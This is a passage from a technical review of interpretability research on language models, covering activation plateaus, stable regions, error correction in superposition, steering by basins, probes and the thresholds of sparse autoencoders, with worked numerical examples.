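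Normalisation alone bends the curve slightly. A straight blend of two perpendicular vectors of equal length shrinks to 0.71 times that length in the middle, so restoring the length makes the direction turn faster there. If normalisation were the only nonlinearity, the slope of the relative distance would be about 0.7 at the start, 1.3 in the middle and 0.5 at the end. Janiak and colleagues found much steeper slopes, above 10, in some pairs. Their untrained models, which also had normalisation, gave nearly straight curves.

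### One stable boundary, many linear ones

Janiak and colleagues compared the two ends of each blend in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B. When a blend crossed one boundary between stable regions, hundreds or thousands of gates typically changed sign.

They call this count a weak lower bound on the number of linear boundaries along the path, because it covers the 4,864 gates in only one of the model's 24 layers, each of which has as many, and misses any gate that switches and then switches back. Qwen2's gates are smooth, so a change of sign marks only an approximate boundary, but the count is so large that this hardly affects the conclusion that stable regions are larger than linear regions.

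Most linear boundaries therefore have little effect on the output by themselves. For example, if a second layer applies the rounding function again, the output stays at 0 up to 4/9 and reaches 1 at 5/9. The two layers together have boundaries at 1/3, 4/9, 5/9 and 2/3, which make five linear regions. Crossing 1/3 switches on a unit in the first layer, but the output stays at 0 because the first layer's result doesn't reach the second layer's threshold until 4/9. The stable region around 0 therefore covers two linear regions, and the jump from 0 to 1 is one narrow linear region with a slope of 9.

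In this example, a stable boundary is a place where the local linear map is steep, regardless of how many units switch there. Shinkle and Heimersheim found that steepness and switching are related in GPT-2 Large. At the jump, the feedforward blocks responded most strongly to small changes in their input, and moderately more units switched than over the same distance elsewhere on the path. The increase in switching did not appear for a pair of prompts without plateaus. It resembles the higher density of boundaries that Black and colleagues found between image classes in InceptionV1. Counting boundaries can thus give a hint about where a stable region ends, but a measure of how much the local map changes, like the one Sharkey suggested, should be more informative.

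### Separate regions for real activations

The comparison between real and artificial activations looks different in newer models. Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They varied the activation along a circle centred on the origin and passing through two activations, and measured how fast the output of a block of layers changed with the angle. The layers compress the space where this speed is low and stretch it where the speed is high.

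Speed peaked between two real activations, with a low-speed basin on either side of the peak. Artificial activations that shared certain statistics with real ones also lay in low-speed basins, but two of them generally lay in the same basin, with no peak between them. In a test on 128 new pairs, the peak was higher for a real pair than for an artificial one 94% to 99.6% of the time.

This complicates the GPT-2 result, in which similar artificial vectors seemed to have no plateau. The models and measures differ, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But in the newer models, artificial vectors also show low sensitivity, so the stretching between real activations is the better sign of distinct regions. Finlayson and colleagues also describe such basins for refusal and particular languages.

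### Explanations other than error correction

Error correction in superposition would produce plateaus, but so would other mechanisms. A model that performs well has to give similar answers to slightly different versions of the same question, so training should make it insensitive to small changes around real activations. This would hold even if the model stored every feature in its own dimension. A random perturbation is also nearly perpendicular to any particular readout direction, so it would have little effect even without this learned insensitivity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim accept that plateaus could reflect learned robustness, with or without error correction.

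That account explains why plateaus are useful but not how the network makes them. When Heimersheim perturbed GPT-2's activations at the last layer instead of the second, the difference between real and random starting points disappeared. The plateau must therefore depend on how the intermediate layers process the perturbation, not only on the conversion into word probabilities.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added a vector for a concept such as "origami" to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Over the following layers, the direction of the residual stream moved back towards its original value. This is weak evidence that the model corrects perturbations, because the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. For example, suppose a perturbation is perpendicular to the original vector and half as long. If the perturbation stayed the same size while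 the original vector grew tenfold, the cosine similarity between the perturbed and unperturbed vectors would rise from 0.89 to 0.999 without any correction.

Hahami and colleagues also found that the component along the added vector decayed roughly exponentially, which growth can't explain. But when they added a vector to one of ten sentences at an early layer and asked the model which sentence it was, the model still identified the right one up to 88% of the time. The later layers must have carried some information about the change in other directions or at other positions.

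*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar return after much larger changes. Activations drifted back towards their usual path fairly reliably after the residual stream was moved to distant points at layers 7, 15 or 23, but not after a move at the second-to-last layer, where little of the network remained to correct the change. A general pull towards typical activations would explain the return without any mechanism for separating features from interference.

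### Curved surfaces

Real activations might also lie on or near a curved surface that fills only a small part of the space. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suggest that plateaus could then arise because later layers return slightly displaced vectors to the surface. This explanation does not require a fixed set of feature directions for the layers to protect.

A curved surface also affects the interpolation test, because a straight line between two points on the surface can leave it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) shows this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week. Moving the activation in a straight line from one day to another made probability jump between days that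 are not adjacent. In some of the paper's tasks, unrelated words became more likely near the middle of the line than any word of the correct type. Moving the activation along the loop instead made the model's answer pass smoothly through the days in between.

Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre and at least 0.80 from every day, which is almost the distance between neighbouring days (0.87). Questions about weekdays would not normally produce an activation there. A jump in the model's output along this line shows how the model handles an unusual vector, but it doesn't show that a barrier separates Monday from Thursday, since there is a smooth route between them around the circle.

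Some straight paths also give smooth changes. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) replaced a word in Llama 3's input with a blend of the input vectors for "apples" and "bananas". As the blend shifted from one to the other, the model's answer to a yes-or-no question changed gradually, and in a sentence about shopping the model treated every blend as a fruit. Apples and bananas are similar in meaning and grammar, so this result fits with the nearly straight curves for "mist" and "dust". It also shows that language models don't switch abruptly between every pair of words.

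### What a blend cannot show

An interpolation curve covers a single line through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It can show that the output jumps between two points, but not how many regions there are, what shape they have, or how much of the space they fill. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their evidence on size indirect. Even the two-dimensional slices through three activations leave out nearly all the directions in which a region could extend.

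A plateau at the last token also doesn't guarantee that the model has discarded the difference between two activation vectors. In normal use, the model processes more tokens afterward, and attention at those tokens can use information from the altered position. The two vectors might give the same next word but different text ten words later. Measuring only the output at the altered token would place both in one stable region.

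A jump also doesn't show which feature caused it. The prompts ending in "was very" and "was in" differ in the last word's part of speech, in what can grammatically follow, and probably in many other features. The blend changes all of these features at once.

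## Do the boundaries in language models follow features?

To test whether one feature can move an activation across a stable boundary, researchers have to push the activation along that feature's direction alone and compare the result with a push that mixes several features. The theory of computation in superposition predicts that a push along one feature should end the plateau sooner than an equally long push split between two. A network that corrects errors feature by feature should respond to a clear change in one feature but suppress the same amount of change when it is spread over several.

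Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ran this test in June 2026, mainly on Gemma-2-9B. For each of 30 short web prompts, they took the last token's activation vector at layer 2 and rotated it towards a chosen direction without changing its length. They then ran the later layers and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. They defined the end of the plateau as the angle at which the median movement over the 30 prompts passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set this threshold at half the largest movement that the weaker direction could produce alone.

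Nobody knows the model's true features, so the experiments had to use candidates. The main candidates were contrastive directions, each the difference between the average activations of two matched sets of prompts. For example, one set might contain "He ran home" and the other "She ran home". There were 33 of these directions, 14 for concepts such as gender and wealth, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. The experiments used the 318 of the 528 possible pairs that had an overlap below 0.1, after making the two directions in each pair exactly perpendicular.

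### From the boundary to an exponent

They assumed that the model's response to a push $v$ depends on how far $v$ reaches along each feature direction $f_i$ (of length 1), raised to a common power $p$:

$$R(v) = F\Big(\sum_i s_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p\Big).$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's sensitivity to feature $i$, and $F$ is any increasing function. The plateau ends when the sum reaches some level $c$.

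Let $r_1$ be the length of push that ends the plateau along the first direction alone. Then $s_1 r_1^p = c$, so $s_1 = c/r_1^p$, and likewise $s_2 = c/r_2^p$. Now push by a length $r$ at an angle $\varphi$ between the two directions. If the other features contribute little, the plateau ends when

$$\left(\frac{r\cos\varphi}{r_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{r\sin\varphi}{r_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

The unknown level $c$ no longer appears, so we can fit $p$ to the measured lengths. (A rotation by an angle $\alpha$ pushes the activation sideways by $\sin\alpha$ times its length.) The curve is an ellipse for $p = 2$ and approaches a rectangle as $p$ grows.

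Suppose each direction alone ends the plateau at length 1. An even split of length $r$ pushes $r/\sqrt2$ along each, so it ends the plateau at

$$r = 2^{\,1/2 - 1/p}.$$

For $p = 2$, $r$ is 1, so splitting the push makes no difference. For $p = 3$, it is 1.12, so the mixture has to be 12% longer. As $p$ goes to infinity, $r$ approaches 1.41. In that limit, each feature has an independent threshold, and the plateau ends only when one feature reaches its threshold.

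### Why an exponent of 2 cannot single out features

With $p = 2$, the sum is a quadratic form, $Q(v)$. Every quadratic form satisfies

$$Q\!\left(\tfrac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt2}\right) + Q\!\left(\tfrac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt2}\right) = Q(d_1) + Q(d_2)$$

for any two directions, so their two even mixtures are on average exactly as sensitive as the directions themselves. If one feature has a sensitivity of 3 and another has 1, the mixtures average 2, which is more than the weaker feature.

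If all features shared the highest sensitivity, they still wouldn't stand out from other directions. When several directions share the highest value of a quadratic form, every combination of them, rescaled to length 1, has that value too. Features in superposition outnumber the dimensions and normally span the whole space, so every direction would be equally sensitive.

The earlier example of 10,000 random feature directions in 1,000 dimensions shows how a higher exponent changes this. With all sensitivities set to 1, a push of length 1 gives these sums:

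| Direction of the push | $p = 2$ | $p = 3$ | $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 11 | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| Even mixture of two features | 11 | 1.21 | 0.53 |
| Random direction | 10 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

With $p = 2$, thousands of small overlaps together outweigh the large one. A higher power shrinks small overlaps much more than large ones, which is also why cubing a readout suppresses interference. Even at $p = 3$, the small overlaps reduce the extra length that an even mixture needs from 12% to 7%, so ignoring them would give an estimated exponent of about 2.5 instead of 3.

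### What the models did

Besides the contrastive directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the 33 most active units of a sparse autoencoder and directions found with MELBO, a method that searches for the pushes with the largest effect on later layers. Their three controls were principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most; random directions, which have no relation to the model; and random differences, which average the differences between unrelated activations and so resemble contrastive directions except that they lack a shared meaning.

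| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean $p$ | 95% confidence interval | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Sparse autoencoder units | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
| Optimised for sensitivity | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |

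The result is clear for contrastive directions, but the interval for the optimised directions almost reaches 2. The formula divides each push by the length at which a push in that direction ends the plateau by itself, so high sensitivity alone doesn't explain the difference.

The contrastive result also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It held with different layers, thresholds, prompt sources and response measures too, with means between 2.24 and 2.63. Gradually rotating 40 contrastive pairs towards random directions steadily lowered the median exponent from about 2.4 to 2.0.

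The effect is small, however. At $p = 2.42$, an even mixture of two features has to be only about 6% longer than a push along one feature to reach the boundary. Each feature is then at 75% of the length at which it would reach the boundary alone. That figure would be 71% if the boundary were equally far away in feature and mixture directions, and 100% if every feature had an independent threshold.

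A boundary can also bulge without any privileged directions. The mixtures all combined the two directions with positive signs, which covers only a quarter of the boundary. A tilted ellipse such as $x^2 + y^2 - 0.23xy = 1$ bulges there by the same 6%, although it comes from a quadratic form. Such tilts would average out in the controls, because random directions have no preferred sign, but they may not for contrastive directions, because every language direction points away from English. Subtracting one direction from the other would distinguish the two cases, because a tilted ellipse is dented on that side, while a boundary with $p$ above 2 bulges on both.

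### A network with known features

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked the method on a toy network with 1,024 hidden units. The network removes noise from 4,096 to 16,384 yes-or-no features, two of which are active at a time. Its activation function, the cube of the hyperbolic tangent, acts as a soft threshold that reduces 0.2 to 0.008 but 1 only to 0.44. The weights are random, and only their sparsity and two overall scales were adjusted, so the network shows what error correction looks like in the test but not whether training produces it.

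With the true feature directions, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4. Rotating the directions until their cosine similarity with the true features was about 0.8 lowered it to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to the values for language models. In a network with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at lengths of 4.1 to 4.3 along single features, 4.7 along an even mixture, and 5.9 along random directions.

They conclude that 2.3 is probably a lower bound, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. This is plausible, but a model with weaker error correction and perfectly chosen directions could give the same number.

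### A high exponent does not identify a feature

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions that maximise the exponent $p$. They found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively conclude that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

Even the "necessary" part is open to doubt. *Francisco Ferreira da Silva's Shortform* describes a test of the J-lens, a method from Anthropic that assigns each token a direction in the residual stream. The 100 pairs of directions tested for Chinese words in Qwen3.6-27B were not privileged in the model, although contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. Because the J-lens has otherwise performed well, the result left Ferreira da Silva with less confidence in both the J-lens and the test. English words were harder to test because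 only one pair of directions had an overlap below 0.1.

### Barriers between real activations

Finlayson and colleagues approached the question from the other side in October 2026, by mapping the boundaries first and then asking what lies on either side. Their circular path through an activation $x$ is

$$\gamma(\theta) = \|x\|\,(\hat x\cos\theta + u\sin\theta),$$

where $\hat x$ is $x$ scaled to length 1 and $u$ is a perpendicular direction. Barriers are the peaks in output speed that separate the basins along such a path. A circle keeps the vector's length constant, whereas their early trials with straight lines ran into trouble with very long vectors.

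The barrier-height test compared real activations with two kinds of synthetic ones. The first kind was drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, and the second was made by shuffling each coordinate separately among real activations. The test assigned a barrier of zero to pairs in the same basin. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.938 for normally distributed activations in Qwen 3 8B to 0.996 for shuffled ones in OLMo 3 7B.

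The covariance of the activations therefore can't explain the barriers. But two random activations from real text differ in the token, the topic, the grammar and much else, so we can't attribute a barrier between them to any one feature.

Real activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, but synthetic ones often shrank at first. After several more layers, their growth rates approached those of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as gradual correction over many layers, although a change in growth rate doesn't show which features the layers restored, if any.

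### Basins for refusal and languages

Finlayson and colleagues looked along directions with a known meaning to link basins to features. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they took the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. At many tokens of a response, a line in this direction crossed two basins, one containing the responses to "Why is the sky blue?" and the other containing the refusals to "How do I poison someone?"

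They then moved only the first token of the response to the harmless question into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens mostly stayed in that basin without further pushing. This shows that crossing the boundary can change behaviour, though a strong enough push along the refusal direction might do the same in a model without basins.

The language maps used two directions at once, from English to Chinese and from English to Greek, in layers 16 to 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each map had three basins, one each for activations from English, Chinese and Greek Wikipedia articles. The English basin was by far the largest. Its barrier formed the top of a T, with the Chinese and Greek basins on either side of the stem.

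These are broad properties that affect nearly every word of the output. The maps don't show whether narrower features, such as a single person's name, have their own basins. A layer with thousands of features could not give each combination a separate basin of this size.

### Choosing how far to push

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. If basins guide the computation, a vector that moves the activation to the middle of the target basin should work better than one that stops short or overshoots. Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. For each token, their method found the point of lowest speed in the steered direction and chose the steering strength that would move the activation there. If the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, usually because the output was already Chinese, they didn't steer.

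The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's most likely next token was Chinese, or clearly not Chinese. In the remaining cases, the token was ambiguous, such as punctuation. Each test used 10,000 tokens of English text.

| Steering strength | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2 | 58.6 | 17.2 | 18.7 |
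| Fixed, tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia activations | 68.1 | 74.8 | 11.2 | 8.2 |
| Chosen by basin | 69.1 | 77.9 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Best possible for each token | 79.1 | 82.4 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

On other web text, the basin method produced 19 percentage points more Chinese tokens and 12 points fewer non-Chinese tokens than untuned steering. Compared with tuned steering, the improvements were 3.1 and 1.6 points. On Wikipedia, the method improved on untuned steering by 10 and 7 points, but on tuned steering by only 1.0 and 0.6. The paper's introduction reports 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens, which matches the relative improvement over tuned steering on other web text (from 8.2% to 6.6%).

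Most of the improvement therefore came from finding a better fixed strength. The basins added a small, statistically significant gain, which was larger on text unlike the tuning data. On Wikipedia, the best possible strengths left less than half as many non-Chinese tokens as the strengths chosen using basins, so steering to the bottom of the basin often isn't the best choice. The study didn't compare the method with simpler ways of adapting the strength to each token, such as rotating every activation by the same angle.

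Ferreira da Silva has some evidence that steering by a fixed angle works well. In Qwen3, steering from English to Mandarin worked best at about 20 degrees, where about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin. The response in later layers peaked near the same angle, and the output began to change at about the angle where the plateau ended. At least for this feature, the boundary in the activations seems to match a change in behaviour.

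### Activations built from autoencoder units

If the units of a sparse autoencoder are the model's features, combining them should produce realistic activations. Giglemiani and colleagues found that activations assembled this way lacked the wide plateaus of real ones. They also pushed real activations in GPT-2 small towards the assembled ones and recorded where the output changed most steeply.

The steepest change came after an average push of length 20.6 towards another real activation, and 26.2 towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. When Giglemiani and colleagues replaced each active autoencoder unit in the target with one that was active about equally often, the average length was 24.8. When they also matched the overlaps with the strongest unit, it fell to 21.7, close to the value for real targets. They conclude that real activations are more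 than a "bag" of autoencoder units, and that the geometric relationships between the units matter.

Their appendix weakens this conclusion. The targets lay at different distances, so they repeated the test with the push measured as a fraction of the distance to the target. They compared each distribution of jumps with the one for real targets, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones:

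| Target | Fixed steps | Steps relative to distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random point | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Units chosen at random | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Units matched for frequency | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Units matched for frequency and overlap | 0.11 | 0.22 |

When distance was controlled for, randomly chosen units did slightly better than matched ones, so matching the overlaps seems to have helped mainly by placing the targets at a realistic distance. All three kinds of assembled activation still resembled real ones much more than random points did, which suggests that the autoencoder's directions matter to the model's computation.

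The missing plateaus are harder to interpret. Heimersheim and Mendel's *Interim research report* predicted plateaus around activations made by adding or removing a couple of autoencoder units. Giglemiani and colleagues instead replaced every active unit, which probably produced combinations that no text would produce, so their result doesn't rule out the prediction. They also tested only one layer of one small model and didn't control for which units normally occur together.

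### Layers that undo each other's work

Error correction should also be visible in what the layers write to the residual stream. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors neighbouring layers add in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before it. Layers further apart didn't oppose each other in this way. In OLMo 7B, the pattern first appeared about a fifth of the way through training.

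One experiment tested for a causal link by scaling one layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. Doubling the contribution made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it made the next layer add something similar in its place, at least in the earlier layers.

The correction applies to some directions and not others. Patrawala and colleagues approximated a layer near a given activation by a matrix $J$, so that a small change $\Delta$ in the layer's input changes what the layer adds by $J\Delta$. They took the eigenvectors of the symmetric part of $J$. An eigenvalue of −1 means the layer completely cancels a change along that eigenvector, and an eigenvalue of 0.5 means it amplifies the change by half. Among the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's contribution, the eigenvalues clustered near −1 and near 0.5. Where neighbouring layers didn't oppose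 each other, the eigenvalues clustered near 0.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. At "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". They didn't test this directly or check whether the cancelled directions correspond to recognisable features. The eigenvectors are also perpendicular by construction, so there can't be more eigenvectors than dimensions on any one input, whereas features in superposition outnumber the dimensions.

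This kind of correction doesn't seem to cause plateaus. GPT-2 and Phi have plateaus, but Patrawala and colleagues found no opposition between neighbouring layers in either family. Where they did find opposition, it grew almost in proportion to the previous layer's contribution. With a threshold, it would appear only for larger contributions, so this looks more like subtraction.

### Other explanations for the exponent

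Training a model to give steady answers could produce plateaus without error correction. But such general robustness doesn't explain why a push along one concept would end a plateau sooner than a push along a mixture of two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore argue that their main result, that the model responds differently to some directions than to their mixtures, holds whatever causes the plateaus.

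It doesn't follow that the model uses superposition. Suppose two features each have a neuron of their own, with the output $\text{ReLU}(x - 0.15)$, and the plateau ends when the vector of outputs reaches length 0.85. One feature alone gets there with a push of length 1. An even split of length $r$ gives an output of length

$$\sqrt2\left(\frac{r}{\sqrt2} - 0.15\right) = r - 0.21,$$

so it needs a push of 1.06. This corresponds to an exponent of about 2.4, the value for contrastive directions, in a network with no overlap between features. The experiments also used only 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They are evidence against a purely quadratic response, but they don't show that the model privileges more directions than it has dimensions.

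Curved surfaces could also explain the result. If real activations lie near a surface and later layers move stray vectors back towards it, a mixture of two concepts might get a weaker response because it lies further from the surface. The exponent should then be highest for concepts that rarely occur together, such as two programming languages, and closer to 2 for common combinations, such as wealth and gender. Wealth and gender had an exponent of 2.40, about the same as the average, which doesn't support this explanation, but one pair is not enough evidence to reject it.

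Feature-specific correction fits the exponents most directly of these accounts, because it predicted the difference between pure and mixed pushes before anyone measured it. All of the accounts are compatible with the basins.

### The missing link to thresholds

These results don't show that ReLU-style thresholds create the boundaries. GPT-2 uses GELU, Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral use SwiGLU, usually without biases, and the toy network used a third function. The feedforward blocks are necessary for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, but their units could produce a plateau together without any single unit acting as a threshold for a feature.

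The two-neuron example gives a rough test of whether fixed ReLU thresholds cause the exponent $p$. If they did, halving the output length that marks the end of the plateau would raise $p$ from 2.4 to 2.8, and doubling it would lower $p$ to 2.2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim halved and doubled their cutoff, and the mean exponent never rose above 2.63. One simple threshold per feature therefore doesn't fit well, although many layers in sequence could behave differently.

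*In search of natural features*, a preliminary study from August 2026, provides more direct evidence. It scores how much a feedforward block behaves like a noise gate, which passes strong signals and blocks weak ones. For a given direction, the score compares the strength of the block's response to small changes when the activation's component along that direction is large with the strength of its response when that component is small. The score is zero for a linear block and positive for a block that reads a feature through a ReLU with a negative bias and writes the result back along the same direction.

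In layer 6 of a version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, random directions scored about zero, real activations scored higher, and the directions of sparse autoencoder units scored higher still. This ordering would be expected if the block applied soft thresholds to features. But some other directions scored far higher than the autoencoder's. A search that started from more than 100,000 tokens always ended at one of four directions, associated with "the", spaces, continuations of words and abstract nouns. The author doubts that most of these are features in the usual sense, and warns that the results may partly reflect the directions in which activations vary most.

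A model that really uses ReLU would allow an exact test. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest the OPT family of language models for this purpose in *Activation plateaus*. Researchers could push an activation along one feature, list every unit that switches on or off where the plateau ends, and check whether those units read that feature.

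## Decoding features with probes and sparse autoencoders

Researchers need a feature's direction, or a good estimate of it, to check whether a unit responds to that feature. A probe uses labelled examples to find the direction for one property chosen in advance, while a sparse autoencoder produces thousands or millions of candidate directions at once, without labels. Each of these decoders divides activation space into its own regions, and the shapes of those regions limit which features it can detect.

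### Probes and their cut-offs

A linear probe with a cut-off reports the property as present when

$$v \cdot h + c > \tau,$$

where training sets the weights $v$ and the constant $c$, and the researcher chooses the cut-off $\tau$. The "on" region is a half-space. If logistic regression fits the probe, $v \cdot h + c$ is the logarithm of the predicted odds, so a cut-off of 0 means a probability of 50% and a cut-off of 2.2 means 90%.

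The best cut-off depends on how rare the property is. Suppose a probe detects 95% of the inputs that have a property and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one input in a thousand has the property, only about 9% of the flagged inputs have it. A test set with equal numbers of inputs with and without the property would hide this problem.

The weights of a good probe can also point in a different direction from the feature itself. For example, if feature 1 has direction (1, 0) and feature 2 has direction (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) read feature 1 perfectly, because their dot product with feature 2's direction is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. But adding (1, −0.75) to the activation vector adds about 1.56 of feature 1 and removes about 0.94 of feature 2. A direction that works well for reading a feature may therefore work poorly for steering.

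### Four ways to switch a unit on

A sparse autoencoder computes a readout $s_i = u_i \cdot h + b_i$ for each of its units, converts the readouts into values $z_i$ that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activation vector as

$$\hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + c.$$

The encoder weights $u_i$ and bias $b_i$ determine when unit $i$ is on. The decoder direction $d_i$ is the autoencoder's estimate of a feature direction. The main designs differ in how they convert readouts to values.

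| Decoder | Value of unit $i$ | Where unit $i$ is on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $s_i$ if positive, otherwise 0 | A half-space, placed by the bias |
| JumpReLU | $s_i$ if above a threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | A half-space, placed by the bias and threshold |
| TopK | $s_i$ if among the $k$ largest readouts, otherwise 0 | A union of pyramids whose sides depend on rival units |
| Iterative sparse coding | Found by a search over all the units together | A region with flat sides that bend where other units switch |

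*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU sparse autoencoders, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adapted TopK from earlier work.

With TopK, a unit has no fixed threshold. If the pentagon's five directions were the units of a TopK autoencoder with no biases, unit 1 would be on in a sector 72 degrees wide for $k = 1$ and 144 degrees wide for $k = 2$. Adding a sixth unit nearby would shrink the sector even if unit 1's weights stayed the same.

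BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest readouts across a batch of inputs, so one input can use more units than another. During training, whether a unit is on depends partly on the other inputs in the batch. After training, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces this selection with a fixed threshold estimated from the training batches, so the region where each unit is on is again a half-space.

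Iterative sparse coding drops the one-step encoder. It searches for the non-negative values that minimise

$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i d_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on activity. Hindupur and colleagues name ISTA, the iterative shrinkage and thresholding algorithm, as a standard way to do this. Basis pursuit is the closely related method that requires an exact fit.

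### One activation vector, several answers

For example, four units in three dimensions might have directions A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0), C = (0, 0, 1) and D = (−2/3, −2/3, 1/3), with each unit's encoder weights equal to its direction. If feature A has the value 0.6 and feature C the value 2.4, the activation vector is (0.6, 0, 2.4). The readouts are 0.6 for A, 0 for B, 2.4 for C and, because of interference, 0.4 for D.

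| Decoder | A | C | D | Squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| ReLU, bias −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Sparse coding, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.02 |

The ReLU bias removes the false detection of D but triples the reconstruction error, because it also subtracts 0.5 from the two correct values. JumpReLU and TopK avoid that increase in error here.

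JumpReLU and TopK can disagree on other inputs. If C is the only active feature, at 1.2, JumpReLU correctly reports C alone, but TopK with $k = 2$ must select two features, so it also reports D at 0.4. If we halve the original vector, TopK still finds both A and C, while JumpReLU misses A because its readout drops to 0.3, below the threshold. If C is active alone at 2.4, D's readout rises to 0.8, and both decoders report D even though it is inactive.

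Sparse coding handles that last case correctly by attributing D's readout to C. ISTA starts with all values at zero. At each step it computes the part of the vector that the current values don't reconstruct, raises the units that match this remainder, and subtracts a small constant from every unit. For the vector in the table, with a step size of 1/2, the estimate for D is 0.15 after one step, then 0.12, 0.07 and 0.02, and reaches zero at the fifth step. By then C accounts for most of the vector, so little of the remainder matches D.

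The drawback is a more complicated region. When C is on and B is off, the condition for D to switch on depends on A. If A is off, the first two coordinates must add up to less than −0.1, but if A is on, the second coordinate must be below −0.2. D's boundary therefore bends where A switches, much as the boundaries of later layers bend in a deep ReLU network. According to Shi and colleagues, one argument for the simpler encoders is that a model's own layers may be unable to use a feature that only an iterative search can read. Nobody seems to have tested this argument.

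### How training sets thresholds, and why values shrink

Training an autoencoder with ReLU units usually minimises the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the unit values, with each decoder direction held at length 1. Without that constraint, training could avoid the penalty by making the values smaller and the directions longer. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder weights, biases and decoder directions together, so the position of a unit's boundary depends on which directions the other units have learned.

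The penalty causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of the values. Suppose a feature has the value $f$ and a single unit represents it. The unit's value $z$ then minimises

$$(f - z)^2 + \lambda z,$$

which gives $z = f - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 1$, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* notes, a feature of value 1 comes out as 1/2. A value of 5 would come out as 4.5. The penalty therefore has the same effect as a bias of $-\lambda/2$.

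A fixed penalty for each active unit, whatever its value, removes this effect. If the penalty is $\lambda$, keeping a feature lowers the total loss when $f^2$ is greater than $\lambda$, and a feature that stays on keeps its full value. A penalty of 0.25 gives the threshold of 0.5 in the worked example.

JumpReLU autoencoders use this fixed price, but it makes their thresholds hard to train. A tiny change in a threshold almost never switches a unit on or off for a given input, so the loss for that input has a slope of zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the slope of the average loss instead:

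$$\big(\text{average error saved by a unit exactly at its threshold} - \lambda\big) \times \text{density of readouts there}.$$

Training a JumpReLU sparse autoencoder involves estimating the gradient for each feature's threshold from inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around that threshold. A window that is too narrow makes the estimate noisy, and one that is too wide makes it biased. If the pre-activations near the threshold come mostly from interference, keeping them reduces reconstruction error only slightly, so training raises the threshold. If they come mostly from a real feature, training lowers it. The sparsity penalty gives no gradient to the other parameters, which are trained only to reduce reconstruction error.

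TopK needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of active units. But the usual training loss doesn't improve a unit that never reaches the top $k$. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of units stopped activating. They reduced this to 7% in an autoencoder with 16 million units by initializing the encoder weights to the decoder directions and training inactive units on the error left by the active ones.

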